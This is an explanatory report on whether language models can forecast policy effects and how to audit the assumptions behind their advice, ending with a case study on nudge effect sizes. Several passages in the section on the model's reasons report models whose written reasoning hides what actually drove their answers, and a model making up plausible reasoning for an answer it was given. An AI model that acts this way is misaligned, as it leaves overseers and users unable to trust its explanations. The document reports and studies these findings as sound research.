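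An adviser without a model would probably look up earlier trials of the same kind of programme, and predictions made that way are harder to beat than an average over unrelated papers. Vivalt approximated this approach with an older collection of development trials, predicting each paper's result from other papers on the same intervention and outcome. After she rescaled the effects to match the size of those in Astra's sample, this method had a mean squared error of 0.035. Astra's error was much lower, at 0.021, but the two errors come from different sets of trials, so the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

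An error of 0.053 SD may be negligible for exam marks, but it matters more for rare behaviour. If 10 percent of untreated men commit robberies, one SD is 0.3, so 0.053 SD is 1.6 percentage points, or 16 percent of the men who would have robbed someone. The invented city's therapy programme breaks even at a 10 percent reduction, so a model with this typical error could easily misjudge whether the programme would break even. Errors may be smaller for rare outcomes than for others, but the city would need to check that against crime trials, and Vivalt's 36 papers include no test of a programme against violence.

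### Why the studies disagree

The four studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Models | Method | Outcomes | Accuracy of the effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashokkumar and colleagues | GPT-4 | Simulated participants | Mostly survey answers | Ranked well, about twice too large |
| Li and Ji | Three small, older models | Simulated participants | Survey answers and an online task | About twice the error of a regression |
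| Batistoni and colleagues | GPT-4o and four open-weight models | Simulated participants | Recorded vaccinations | Mostly no better than forecasting no effect |
| Vivalt | Six models, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Astra | Direct forecasts | Mixed | Better than both simple benchmarks |

Some of the difference arises because newer models forecast better. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested two models' direct forecasts of a large experiment on emotions and gender. The correlation between forecasts and results was 0.07 for GPT-3.5 and 0.89 for GPT-4. Progress is more gradual in Vivalt's study. On the papers released since May, mean squared error fell from 0.030 for GPT-5.1 to 0.023 for GPT-5.5 and 0.021 for Astra, and even GPT-5.1 beat both benchmarks.

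The method probably matters too. A simulation has to get two averages right, one with the intervention and one without, and an error in only one changes the estimated effect by the same amount. Suppose a message raises the share of people who recycle from 40 to 43 percent. A simulation that gives 40 and 46 percent is off by only 3 points in one group, but it doubles the effect from 3 points to 6. In a direct forecast, the model estimates the difference between the groups and can draw on information in its training data about similar trials, including how small most effects are. None of the four studies used both methods with the same model on the same trials, so they can't show how much of Vivalt's better result comes from the method and how much from the models.

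Simulated participants are less accurate on behaviour than on attitudes. Of the three outcomes in Li and Ji's data, action had the largest errors. In Batistoni and colleagues' trials, the models had to predict whether people would get vaccinated, often from a profile that recorded only details such as age and income. GPT-4 did best where the outcome was mostly an answer to a question. Policies on crime, health and saving aim to change behaviour, so its most impressive correlation is for the kind of outcome least relevant to them. Vivalt's results suggest that direct forecasts can work for behaviour, but her headline figures pool behaviour with beliefs, test scores and other outcomes.

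The experiments' results may also have been in the models' training data. GPT-4o put the effect of the Swedish payment at 4.2 points, which matches the published estimate rather than the 4.7 points among the participants it was supposed to predict. It seems to have memorized the published result, although nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the training data to confirm this. Models don't always recall what they were trained on, however. OLMo 2, one of the open-weight models, did not reproduce the Swedish trial's results even though the trial is in its public training data.

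Vivalt took more precautions. She excluded papers whose findings had leaked early through talks, abstracts or the press, and asked the models to report any results they remembered. They reported no results for the papers she kept, but did report results for some that she excluded. She also removed the papers that were forecast best, one by one, in case those were the leaked ones. Each model still beat the average of the remaining papers after she had removed about half.

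If a model learned the results of the Liberian therapy trial in training, it should use them when a city asks about therapy. But its forecast of those results can't count as evidence that it would forecast an untested programme well.

The choice between these studies can determine whether a programme looks worth funding. Suppose a model forecasts that therapy will cut violence by 12 percent. If it exaggerates as little as Astra did, the corrected figure is 12 × 0.86 = 10.3 percent, just above the city's break-even effect. If it exaggerates as much as GPT-4's simulated participants did, the figure is 6 percent and the programme loses money. For a direct forecast from a current model, 0.86 is the better starting point. The city could improve on it by comparing the model's forecasts with the results of recent trials of crime programmes and using the slope from that comparison.

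### Human experts make similar mistakes

An imperfect model can still be useful, since the alternative is usually a person's judgement. Researchers can post planned studies on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where academics and others forecast the results. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed the platform's first 100 projects, with 53,298 forecasts and results for 66 of the projects. On average, forecasters overestimated treatment effects, but the average forecast for a study predicted its result quite well. People therefore resemble GPT-4 in ranking effects usefully but exaggerating their size.

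The usual signs of a good adviser did little to identify accurate forecasters. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, but expertise in the study's field made no difference, and people who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. The models' stated uncertainty in Vivalt's later study was a better guide, because it generally rose with their errors. An official might therefore do better to trust the model with the narrowest range than the most confident person.

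Experts can also be too pessimistic, as they were about the ten-year effect of therapy in Liberia. A city that routinely halved expert forecasts would have been even further off in that case. One striking case doesn't overturn an average over 66 projects, but the general tendency to overestimate comes from a mixture of studies, and long-run effects may well differ.

In direct comparisons, GPT-4 has predicted experimental results roughly as well as people have. Its simulated participants were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts of the survey experiments, and in the megastudies their correlations with the results were comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. In Lippert and colleagues' test, the average forecast of 119 experts had a correlation of 0.87 with the results, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4. Vivalt did not collect human forecasts for her 2026 papers, so her study can't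 show whether current models predict better than people, or by how much.

Combining forecasts from people and models helps because they make partly different errors. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone. The prediction platform recommends averaging even a small group of forecasts, giving more weight to people with a good record, and moving the result toward what similar programmes have achieved. If a group expects a 20 percent reduction and similar programmes have achieved 6 percent, moving halfway gives 13 percent. This adjustment is needed because averaging cancels errors in opposite directions but does not correct optimism that the forecasters share.

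### Which assumptions can be scored

Scoring an assumption about how changeable people are requires a measured outcome, a comparison group, and a forecast made before the result arrives. Assumptions about how people respond to their circumstances can often be tested this way. Trials of defaults, prices, reminders and payments appear every month, and many report results within a year, so a city can test a model on dozens of them before relying on it.

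It is harder to check a model's forecasts of whether an effect will last, mainly because the results take years to arrive. Blattman and colleagues needed ten years to learn that the effect of therapy in Liberia had grown. A city can't wait until 2036 to score a forecast made today, and by then nobody will be using the same model. It can partly avoid the wait by using old trials with new follow-ups. If researchers will publish the ten-year results of a 2016 programme next month, the city can give a current model the one-year results and have it forecast the ten-year results now. Few such studies exist, so the score will be rough.

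Predictions about how people differ can be scored in principle, and some of Vivalt's questions were about subgroups. But subgroup results are noisy, and a trial that measures an average effect adequately may give only a poor estimate for the riskiest tenth of its participants. A model's accuracy may also differ between groups. Bickley notes that GPT-4 forecast the responses of white and Republican Americans somewhat better than those of others. A model with a good overall score could still be wrong about the few hundred young men who matter to the mayor.

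Beliefs about people's dispositions can be scored only through something measurable. If a trial tests its participants for impulsiveness five years later, a model can forecast their scores, but the accuracy of the forecast can't show whether a better score reflects a change in character.

Large social changes are even harder to predict. The Forecasting Collaborative ran two tournaments in which teams of social scientists forecast trends in American society, such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias. In the first, 86 teams used past data to make monthly forecasts for a year. On average, they did no better than simple statistical models, such as one that projects the historical average. The forecasts could be scored once the year's data came in, but they were forecasts of overall trends, and there was no second society without a given policy to show what that policy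 had changed.

Change over generations meets none of the conditions for scoring a model's predictions. Historical evidence bears on whether two centuries of schooling, policing and trade can make a people much less violent, but there has been only one history, with no comparison group, and the model's training data already includes accounts of how it turned out. A prediction about the next two centuries can't be checked within anyone's lifetime. A good record of predicting one-year trials is therefore weak evidence that a model's assumptions about how far people could change in a hundred years are correct.

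## Testing whether the advice depends on the assumption

A model can forecast the effects of programmes accurately and still give advice that does not depend on those forecasts. If it would recommend therapy for violent men whether therapy cut violence by 2 percent or by 20, a city gains nothing by correcting the forecast. Researchers can test for this by changing the assumed effect and checking whether the advice changes. Published studies have mostly instead compared AI policy advice with what experts or political parties recommend.

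### Comparisons with experts

Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Would an LLM Do?*, had six models choose among four policies in scenarios about homelessness in South Bend, Barcelona, Johannesburg and Macau. GPT-4.1 made the same first choice as a local expert in six of ten South Bend scenarios and five of ten Johannesburg scenarios. Random guessing would match two or three times in ten. On ten scenarios set in no particular city, GPT-4.1 agreed with the South Bend expert six times and with the Johannesburg expert twice, while the two experts agreed with each other four times. With one expert per city and so few scenarios, these figures can't show whether GPT-4.1 generally departs from expert opinion.

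One disagreement, over an open-air drug scene in Johannesburg, does involve an assumption about behaviour. The expert preferred a surge in policing. GPT-4.1 ranked that last and chose a supervised consumption site, on the grounds that policing "risks rights for limited gain". That phrase combines a moral objection with an assumption that policing would achieve little. Le Coz and colleagues didn't ask GPT-4.1 to choose again assuming that policing would work, so it is unclear which of the two produced the ranking.

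They also simulated three Barcelona scenarios in which GPT-4.1 and the expert disagreed, and GPT-4.1's policies met homeless people's needs somewhat better than the expert's. But the simulation used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to determine how each policy would change the simulated people's behaviour, so the comparison is only as reliable as DeepSeek-R1's own assumption about how changeable people are.

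In *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, a study in China, Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025) removed the recommendations from ten published papers on social security and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 write new ones. Three experts ranked the human and AI recommendations without knowing who had written them. DeepSeek-R1 came first for nine of the ten papers, and GPT-4o came last for nine. The human recommendations may have ranked lower because DeepSeek-R1 condensed them into bullet points before the experts saw them.

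The experts found DeepSeek-R1's plans weaker than the human ones on cost, risk and likely resistance. Ke and colleagues attribute this to models designing policy under "frictionless assumptions", without regard to conflicts of interest or obstacles to carrying out a plan. They did not test this explanation, but one of the plans fits it. To get delivery riders to join social insurance, DeepSeek-R1 proposed tax rebates and a 5 percent higher pension after ten years of unbroken contributions. The plan describes the cost as manageable because more riders would join. Its finances thus depend on how strongly riders respond to a reward many years away, which it does not estimate.

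RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a small pilot closer to the mayor's problem. A model drafted a strategy against violent crime, then revised it repeatedly in response to criticism from simulated stakeholders. The revised strategy was more detailed and better aligned with evidence than one produced from a single request. The pilot did not examine what either strategy assumed about the people it was meant to influence.

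### Political slant

Much more research has gone into the politics of models' answers, mostly using questionnaires, on which models tend to come out left of centre. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found the same with Smartvote, a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to compare candidates, but not when models voted on 48 real Swiss referenda. Barmettler measured each model's slant by correlating parties' left-to-right positions with how often the model agreed with them. Across eight models, the average was −0.77 on the questionnaire, meaning much more agreement with the left, and 0.34 on the referenda, where most models agreed most with centrist parties.

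Some of this shift may come from the method. The questionnaire had four possible answers and the referenda only two. The votes also took place between 2021 and 2026, so a model could have memorized some results and chosen the majority position, which would make it look centrist. GPT-5.4 matched the outcome of 47 of the 48 votes. Still, the referenda are another reason not to infer a model's recommendations from its answers to general statements. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) also uses concrete proposals but reports a slightly different result, with left-leaning or centrist tendencies and a bias against right-wing conservative parties.

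A slant in beliefs about what policies do is closer to a malleability assumption. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, gave 20 models questions from published economics papers, such as whether a policy raised or lowered employment. They focused on 878 questions where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different answers and one side was right. Seventeen models were more accurate when the interventionists were right. The average gap was 10.5 percentage points, or 9.5 after the researchers matched questions on difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 leaned slightly the other way.

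The gap may have a non-political cause. Interventionists were right on 58 percent of these questions, so a model that guesses the more common finding will do better on the questions where they were right. The models' answers favoured the interventionist side about 60 percent of the time, which is close to the true share. Lee and colleagues didn't ask for policy advice, so a model with slanted beliefs might still recommend the same policies as one without them.

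### The nearest experiments

A limited search found no study that changes a model's belief about how people respond to a policy and then records its advice. The nearest experiments change beliefs about other things. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 350. They then set it tasks in which the fact mattered, such as writing code for a smart oven. The model generally used the false fact, whether it came from the prompt or from extra training, except when the fact was blatantly wrong. Changing what a model takes to be true can therefore change what it does, at least in tasks like these.

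The same approach can be applied to policy advice in three steps, each a standard method. The design and numbers here are invented. They build on the example of the city's therapy programme, which costs $2 million and breaks even if it reduces violence by 10 percent.

### Step one: compare beliefs with advice

The researcher asks, say, ten models for forecasts and recommendations on twelve programmes in crime, health, saving and climate, with the forecast and the recommendation requested in separate sessions. Because programmes differ in cost, the researcher divides each forecast by the programme's break-even effect. The therapy programme breaks even at 10 percent, so a forecast of 12 percent becomes 1.2. If the advice depends on the assumption, models should recommend programmes with high ratios more often.

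A correlation between a model's forecasts and its recommendations across programmes may reflect popularity, since the model may forecast large effects for popular programmes and also recommend them because they are popular. Comparing different models on the same programme avoids this problem, but there are few independent models to compare. Barmettler found a correlation of −0.25 between eight models' positions on the questionnaire and their votes. With so few models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.55, so the true relationship could be strong in either direction.

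There is some reason to expect a clear relationship between assumptions and advice in current models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models sixteen questions about each of 500 cases in three fields, including the survey experiments that Ashokkumar and colleagues collected. Some questions asked how likely it was that one message would have a larger effect than another, and others asked for a decision, such as which message to prioritise in a follow-up experiment. Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict all sixteen answers. For the most capable models, this number ranked pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time. The probability these models stated when asked directly predicted the answers nearly as well.

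*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found a gap between models' stated probabilities and their decisions in medical diagnosis. If a stated probability contains everything a model has worked out about a patient, the model's decision should give no further clue to whether the patient is ill. The decisions did give further clues, though the gap was small for the strongest models. In both studies, the right decision depended mainly on an unknown fact, such as whether the patient was ill. Policy advice also involves costs, rights and politics, so the relationship between a model's stated beliefs and its advice may well be weaker.

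Even a strong correlation between a model's forecasts and its recommendations would not show that the forecasts cause the recommendations. A model trained on text that praises therapy could forecast large effects from therapy and recommend funding it without basing the recommendation on the forecast.

### Step two: supply the effect at random

To test for a causal link, the researcher sets the effect and watches the advice:

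> A city can spend $2 million on eight weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy for 1,000 people at high risk of violence. Without the programme, they will be responsible for about 200 violent incidents next year. The city values each incident averted at $100,000. Assume the programme reduces incidents by 15 percent for one year and has no effect after that. Should the city fund it? Answer "fund" or "do not fund".

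Each run uses a new session and a reduction drawn at random from 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 percent. The paraphrase is also chosen at random, so no wording always appears with the same percentage. In another hundred runs, the prompt gives no reduction and specifies only that any effect lasts one year.

| Reduction supplied | Runs recommending funding, out of 100 |
|---|---:|
| 5% | 5 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 70 |
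| 20% | 85 |
| 25% | 95 |
| None | 85 |

Support rises from 5 runs to 95, so this model's advice depends heavily on the assumed effect. If support had stayed between 80 and 85 runs whatever the assumed effect, the advice would not depend on it, and the city could stop testing.

The prompt needs the word "assume" because if it instead said that a study had found a 15 percent reduction, a sensible model would combine that finding with its own prior, as a human adviser should. The model's support would then reflect both, and the table would no longer show what it recommends at each effect.

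### Step three: infer the implied effect

When the prompt states no reduction, the model recommends funding in 85 runs, the same number as when the prompt states a 20 percent reduction. The treatment effect it seems to assume, called its implied effect, is therefore about 20 percent.

When the figures don't match so neatly, the researcher can fit a line. The log-odds of funding are the natural logarithm of the number of runs that recommend it divided by the number that don't, so 85 against 15 gives 1.73. Fitting log-odds = a + b × effect to the five supplied reductions gives a = −3.54 and b = 0.27, so the implied effect is (1.73 + 3.54) / 0.27, or about 19.5 percent. Because results vary by chance, 85 out of 100 runs is compatible with a true rate between about 78 and 92 percent, which corresponds to an implied effect between roughly 18 and 22 percent. Error in the other rows widens that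 range further.

Suppose the same model forecasts a 12 percent reduction when asked directly. According to the table, a 12 percent effect should produce support in about 58 runs, well short of 85. Either the model uses a more optimistic figure when it gives advice than when it makes a forecast, or something other than the effect is adding to its support.

Doubling the cost helps to tell these apart. At $4 million the programme breaks even at a 20 percent reduction. If the model assumes 20 percent, its support with no reduction supplied should therefore fall from 85 runs to about 50, roughly the level at $2 million with a supplied reduction of 10 percent. If support stays near 85, the model isn't weighing an effect against the cost, and the 20 percent figure doesn't show what it assumes. The researcher should also repeat some of the supplied reductions at the higher cost, to confirm that support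 at 20 percent falls to about 50.

A very capable model may do the arithmetic and recommend funding every time the reduction exceeds 10 percent. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models come closer to such a sharp threshold. Support would then be 100 at reductions of 15, 20 and 25 percent, and if it were also 100 with no reduction supplied, the researcher would learn only that the implied effect is above 10 percent. The researcher can instead supply no reduction and raise the price until support falls to half. If that happens at $4 million, the implied effect is again 20 percent.

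Smolin and Wilder's method is the closest published parallel to this step. They used models' decisions to infer the probability at which each model switched from one choice to the other. The strongest model switched close to the probability given in its instructions. Weaker models switched at different probabilities when the same problem was presented as a bet, a pair of costs or a stated threshold. An implied effect found with one wording may not hold for another, so the researcher should try several.

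The implied effect also comes from averaging support over runs that may assume different effects. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times before stating a probability, and about half of the variation in the answers was associated with which piece of reasoning preceded them. If half of the city's runs assumed a 5 percent reduction and half assumed 25, support would be (5 + 95) / 2 = 50. That looks like an implied effect of 10 percent, although the average assumption is 15 and no run assumed 10. A user who asks once would get advice based on either 5 or 25 percent.

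How long the effect lasts can also distort the figure. The prompt fixes the duration at one year because a model might otherwise assume a smaller effect that lasts longer. To learn what the model assumes about duration, the researcher can fix the size of the effect and vary how long it lasts.

### Rival explanations

The implied effect comes from comparing the same request with and without a number, so anything that raises support equally in both versions cancels out. For example, a model that favors therapy regardless of its effect will recommend it more often in every row of the table. Such a preference doesn't fully cancel out if it is stronger in one version than in the other, which is quite likely because other considerations can influence the recommendation more when the request gives no figure.

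One of them is a habit of agreeing, since the prompt proposes a programme and the model may simply endorse it. The researcher should ask in half of the runs whether the city should turn the programme down. Suppose that when the prompt supplies no reduction, 85 runs favour funding under the original question and 40 under the reversed one. The average is 62.5, and if the reversal makes no difference in the other rows, the implied effect drops from 20 percent to about 13. Models can also have the opposite habit. In Barmettler's referenda, Grok 4.20 voted no 45 times out of 48, at nearly the same rate on progressive and conservative proposals.

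The rise in support could also be a reaction to larger numbers of any kind. To check, the researcher replaces the reduction in violence with an irrelevant percentage, such as the share of therapy sessions held in the evening, and varies it from 5% to 25%. Support should stay flat if larger numbers alone don't raise it.

The model may also follow the supplied number without accepting it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found that when a small model, Qwen3-8B, went along with a false fact in its prompt, it nearly always named the prompt as the source, and its internal activity still registered the fact as false. This isn't a problem for the runs with a supplied effect, which only need to show what the model recommends at each effect. But those runs can't show that the model assumes any effect when the prompt gives none, which is why the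 check with a doubled cost matters.

Political cues can get into a prompt by accident, as when a model connected to the mayor's files happens to read an email complaining about soft sentencing. Besides removing such cues, the researcher can add them on purpose, so that the user appears progressive in some runs, conservative in others, and gives no sign of their politics in the rest. If the advice implies an effect of 25 percent for the progressive user and 10 percent for the conservative one, it depends on who is asking. The researcher can then ask for direct forecasts under the same three conditions to see whether the model also changes its factual claims to suit the user, or only its recommendation.

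The easiest way to detect moral reasons for rejecting a policy is to make the policy implausibly effective. The researcher offers patrols at the same price as therapy and tells the model that they reduce crime by up to 60 percent. If the model hardly ever recommends patrols even at 60 percent, its objection does not depend on whether they work. Adding that the patrols will stop nobody wrongly would show whether wrongful stops were the reason. Researchers could test GPT-4.1's rejection of policing in Johannesburg this way. The test may not distinguish a moral objection from a political slant, but the practical result for the city is similar because better evidence about patrols would change neither.

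### Why the model's reasons are not enough

It would be much easier to ask the model why it recommends therapy, or to read its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Researchers have tested whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer, usually by changing one detail of a prompt and seeing whether the answer changes.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven models making hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. On 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when a sentence in the application identified the applicant as belonging to a minority religion. Where the decision changed, religion appeared as a reason in only 12.4 percent of the model's responses. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, each explanation would have seemed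 sound to someone who read it alone, but the rejection treated the applicant's debts as decisive and the approval treated them as outweighed by good credit.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length, have the same weakness. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which such models relied on a hint but acknowledged doing so less than 20 percent of the time.

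In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied how 15 open-weight models responded to user preferences, including liberal and conservative politics. Some prompts stated the preference in the user's message. In others, it appeared in emails, notes or a browsing history that a software tool had fetched. When an answer matched the preference, every model was less likely to have written that it was tailoring the answer if the preference had come through the tool. Telling models to attribute each piece of information to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap in seven models, but in four of those this was mostly because unreported matches became more common for preferences in the user's message.

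Some of those matches are probably coincidence. Each question had two sides, so a model that ignored the preference could still match it about half the time and would have no influence to report. Overall, answers matched the preference in 43 to 58 percent of cases. The results from Gema and colleagues are therefore better evidence of what models write than of how much a user's politics changes their advice.

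*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 which found that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to perform the task. A model that multiplies 200 incidents by 20 percent and by $100,000 in its written reasoning probably does rely on that calculation. But the model may not explain where the 20 percent came from. It might have recalled the figure from trials or picked it to support a conclusion it had already reached. In the second case, the arithmetic could be correct and the mayor would still be misled about why the model recommends therapy.

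Models can partly describe what drives their choices. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose between options on behalf of various characters, inferred from the choices how much weight the models gave each attribute, and asked the models to report those weights. For weights the researchers had not trained into the models, the correlations between reported and actual weights were 0.46 and 0.40. A correlation of 0.46 means that the reports account for about a fifth of the variation in the actual weights. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.71 and 0.70, but *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) cautions that this training may have taught the models facts about their own preferences, which they then recall without observing how they decide.

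*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses the same comparison to score a model's faithfulness. A city could adapt it by asking the model, in a new session after the three steps, what reduction in violence its recommendation assumed. If the answers track the implied effects across a dozen programmes, the city can ask the model directly in future; otherwise it has to keep inferring the assumption from the advice.

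### Evidence from internal activity

Before writing a word, a model computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, and researchers with access to them can look for influences that the text leaves out. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), Anthropic researchers traced these computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where it had made up a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it had been given. The written reasoning did not show that it had been made up.

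A probe, a small statistical program trained to detect one thing from the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer, takes less computing power. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes work in which probes predicted whether a model would use a hint. They did as well as a second language model that read the full reasoning, and better when applied after the first model had finished reasoning.

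For the therapy programme, a researcher could train a probe on the runs with a supplied reduction to tell from the model's internal activity whether the prompt said 5 percent or 25 percent, then apply it to the runs without one. A reading near 20 percent would support the implied effect from step three with evidence that doesn't depend on the recommendation. But the probe might have learned only to detect the printed number, so the researcher should first check that it works on prompts that describe the effect indirectly, such as a fall from 200 incidents to 170. Even then, the reading would show only that the model represents an effect of that size. To test whether the advice depends on it, the researcher would have to alter the internal activity and see whether the recommendation changes.

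Extra training allows a more direct experiment because it can change the model's belief without putting a number in the prompt. Slocum and colleagues trained models on tens of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took a false claim for granted. The models often defended the claim when challenged, and their internal activity when processing it was much like their activity for true claims. Models that had only read the claim in a prompt tended to abandon it under pressure. The method worked poorly for claims that contradict basic knowledge, but reductions in violence of 5 percent and 25 percent are both believable.

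A researcher could train two copies of a model on documents that differ only in how large an effect they report for therapy, then ask both for a plan to reduce violence. The documents would have to report the effect without recommending anything, or the training would teach the advice along with the belief. If one copy recommends therapy and the other recommends patrols, the assumption decides the advice when the user supplies no figures, which is the most natural setting.

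Training a separate copy of a model for every effect takes a lot of compute. Sutradhar and Roger trained one model to treat as true whatever fact appears in a special part of its prompt. After training on ten thousand facts, it used new ones as its own knowledge 86 percent of the time on simple questions, up from 9 percent, and its internal activity no longer marked them as false. A researcher could use this method to test many effects on one model. But the model abandoned these facts under challenge more easily than facts learned through separate training, and the main results come from a small model.

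All of these methods require reading a model's internal numbers or retraining it. Outsiders can retrain some commercial models, as *Self-Interpretability* did with GPT-4o, but they can't read the internal numbers of ChatGPT or Claude. Anyone who can send a model several hundred prompts can run the three steps.

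## Worked case: nudges and other behavioural interventions

A nudge changes how a choice is presented, for example by rewording a letter or preselecting an option, without forbidding anything or much changing people's economic incentives. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the idea in their 2008 book *Nudge*. Researchers have since tested nudges in hundreds of trials, so an audit can check advice about them against measured effects. But the average effect in academic journals is about six times the average in the records of two American government teams, and some advice is sound only if the larger figure is right.

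### What each kind of nudge assumes

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) sorts nudges by whether they change the structure of a choice, help people carry out a decision, or supply information.

The best-known structural nudge is the default, which determines what happens to people who do nothing. European countries that register everyone as an organ donor unless they object have registration rates nearly 60 percentage points higher than countries where people must sign up. The countries differ in other ways, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to national character. Like automatic pension enrolment, the organ donor default doesn't require people's dispositions to change and assumes only that many people will keep it.

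People also use the word "default" for weaker interventions, such as posting patients an appointment for a flu jab. *RCTs to Scale*, a working paper by DellaVigna and Linos (2020), doesn't count this as a default, because the patient still has to act, by attending, to get vaccinated. The distinction matters when critics list defaults that backfired. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions*, by Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), cites a colonoscopy study in which attendance was 22 percent lower among people who received a prearranged appointment than among people who had to book their own, but by the stricter definition that study didn't test a default.

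Reminders and commitment schemes both assume that people already want to act but have forgotten or put it off. In one such scheme, Save More Tomorrow, employees agree in advance to put part of their future pay rises into a pension. Participants' average saving rate rose from 3.5 to 13.6 percent of pay, but someone with no wish to save would have had little reason to sign up. Other nudges can also depend on what people already want. *The role of attention and health goals in nudging healthy food choice* reports a food nudge that worked only on people whose goals already matched it.

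Lessons and campaigns assume the most about how changeable people are. People have to notice the message, believe it, form an intention and then act, and some drop out at each step. In an invented example, if half of a company's staff read a leaflet about pensions, a fifth of those readers change their minds and a quarter of that group join the plan, the leaflet raises membership by 2.5 percentage points. *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which conversations with a chatbot strengthened people's intentions. The gain had disappeared by day 45, and people did not report acting any differently.

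### An average of 0.43, or nearly zero

Mertens and colleagues combined about 450 effects from more than 200 publications in a meta-analysis. They first reported an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, then lowered it to 0.43 after correcting their data. This means the average nudged person does better than about 67 percent of people who were not nudged. They also found signs of publication bias, the tendency for successful trials to be published more often than unsuccessful ones, but did not adjust the 0.43 figure for it.

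*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data by averaging several bias corrections, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. The last column below gives a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. A value of 10 means the results are ten times as probable if the true average effect is zero as if it isn't, and a value of 1 favours neither hypothesis.

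| Kind of nudge | Average before correction (SD) | Average after correction (SD) | Bayes factor for a zero average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 9.1 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 33.8 |

The title of the reanalysis is accurate but easy to misread, because an overall Bayes factor of 0.95 gives no evidence either way about whether nudges work on average. Using only the most precise estimate from each study, Maier and colleagues found an average effect of 0.11 and weak evidence for an effect. The strongest evidence for an average effect of zero is for information nudges, which have to change what people believe or notice. Whether structural nudges work on average is still unclear, since their corrected average effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.43.

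A reanalysis of climate studies found a similar pattern. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) corrected 144 estimates of how interventions that offer no payment affect the behaviour of households and individuals. The average effect fell from 0.09 SD to zero, with a Bayes factor of 63.5 in favour of no average effect. The average for information interventions again fell to zero. For nudges in the narrow sense, the average of 11 estimates fell from 0.35 to 0.17 SD, and the evidence was inconclusive. This is only partly independent support, because Bartoš worked on both papers and they use the same family of methods. The overall result also depends on how the correction treats small studies. When Hardaker and colleagues left out the models that assume small studies exaggerate effects, the Bayes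 factor dropped to 0.78, which is too close to 1 to support either conclusion.

Other approaches give figures between these extremes. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three more corrections to the Mertens data and got averages from −0.01 to 0.08. The 2025 review by Szaszi and colleagues cites an average of 0.23 in trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance. Registration makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

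### Trials that nobody could leave out

Statistical corrections rely on assumptions about the missing trials. In the final version of *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided this by obtaining every trial that two large American nudge units had run, whatever the result. Nudge units are government teams that test behavioural interventions, mostly letters, emails and postcards.

| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
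|---|---:|---:|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Average effect (percentage points) | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| Increase over the comparison group | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Median people per treatment group | 484 | 10,006 |

Both samples exclude defaults and payments. The 1.4-point effect is clearly distinguishable from zero, so the nudge units' records contradict both the claim that nudges do nothing and the claim that they do a great deal.

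Selective publication could produce such a gap. Suppose 100 research teams each test the same letter, which really raises vaccination by 2 percentage points. Each trial is small, with a standard error of 3 points, so the estimates vary widely. By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here is 5.9 points. About ten teams will find a significant increase, all of them by overestimating the effect. If only those ten results were published, the average published effect would be 7.3 points.

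Now suppose all ten teams publish, but only one in ten of the other 90 does. A reader would find 19 papers with an average effect of 4.5 points, more than twice the true effect, even though no team made a mistake or dishonestly hid anything. If each trial had 25 times as many people, the standard error would be 0.6 points, about 92 teams would get a significant result, and the published average would be 2.1 points. The letter and its effect are invented, but the one-in-ten rate comes from the working paper, where DellaVigna and Linos estimated how often trials without a significant result are published.

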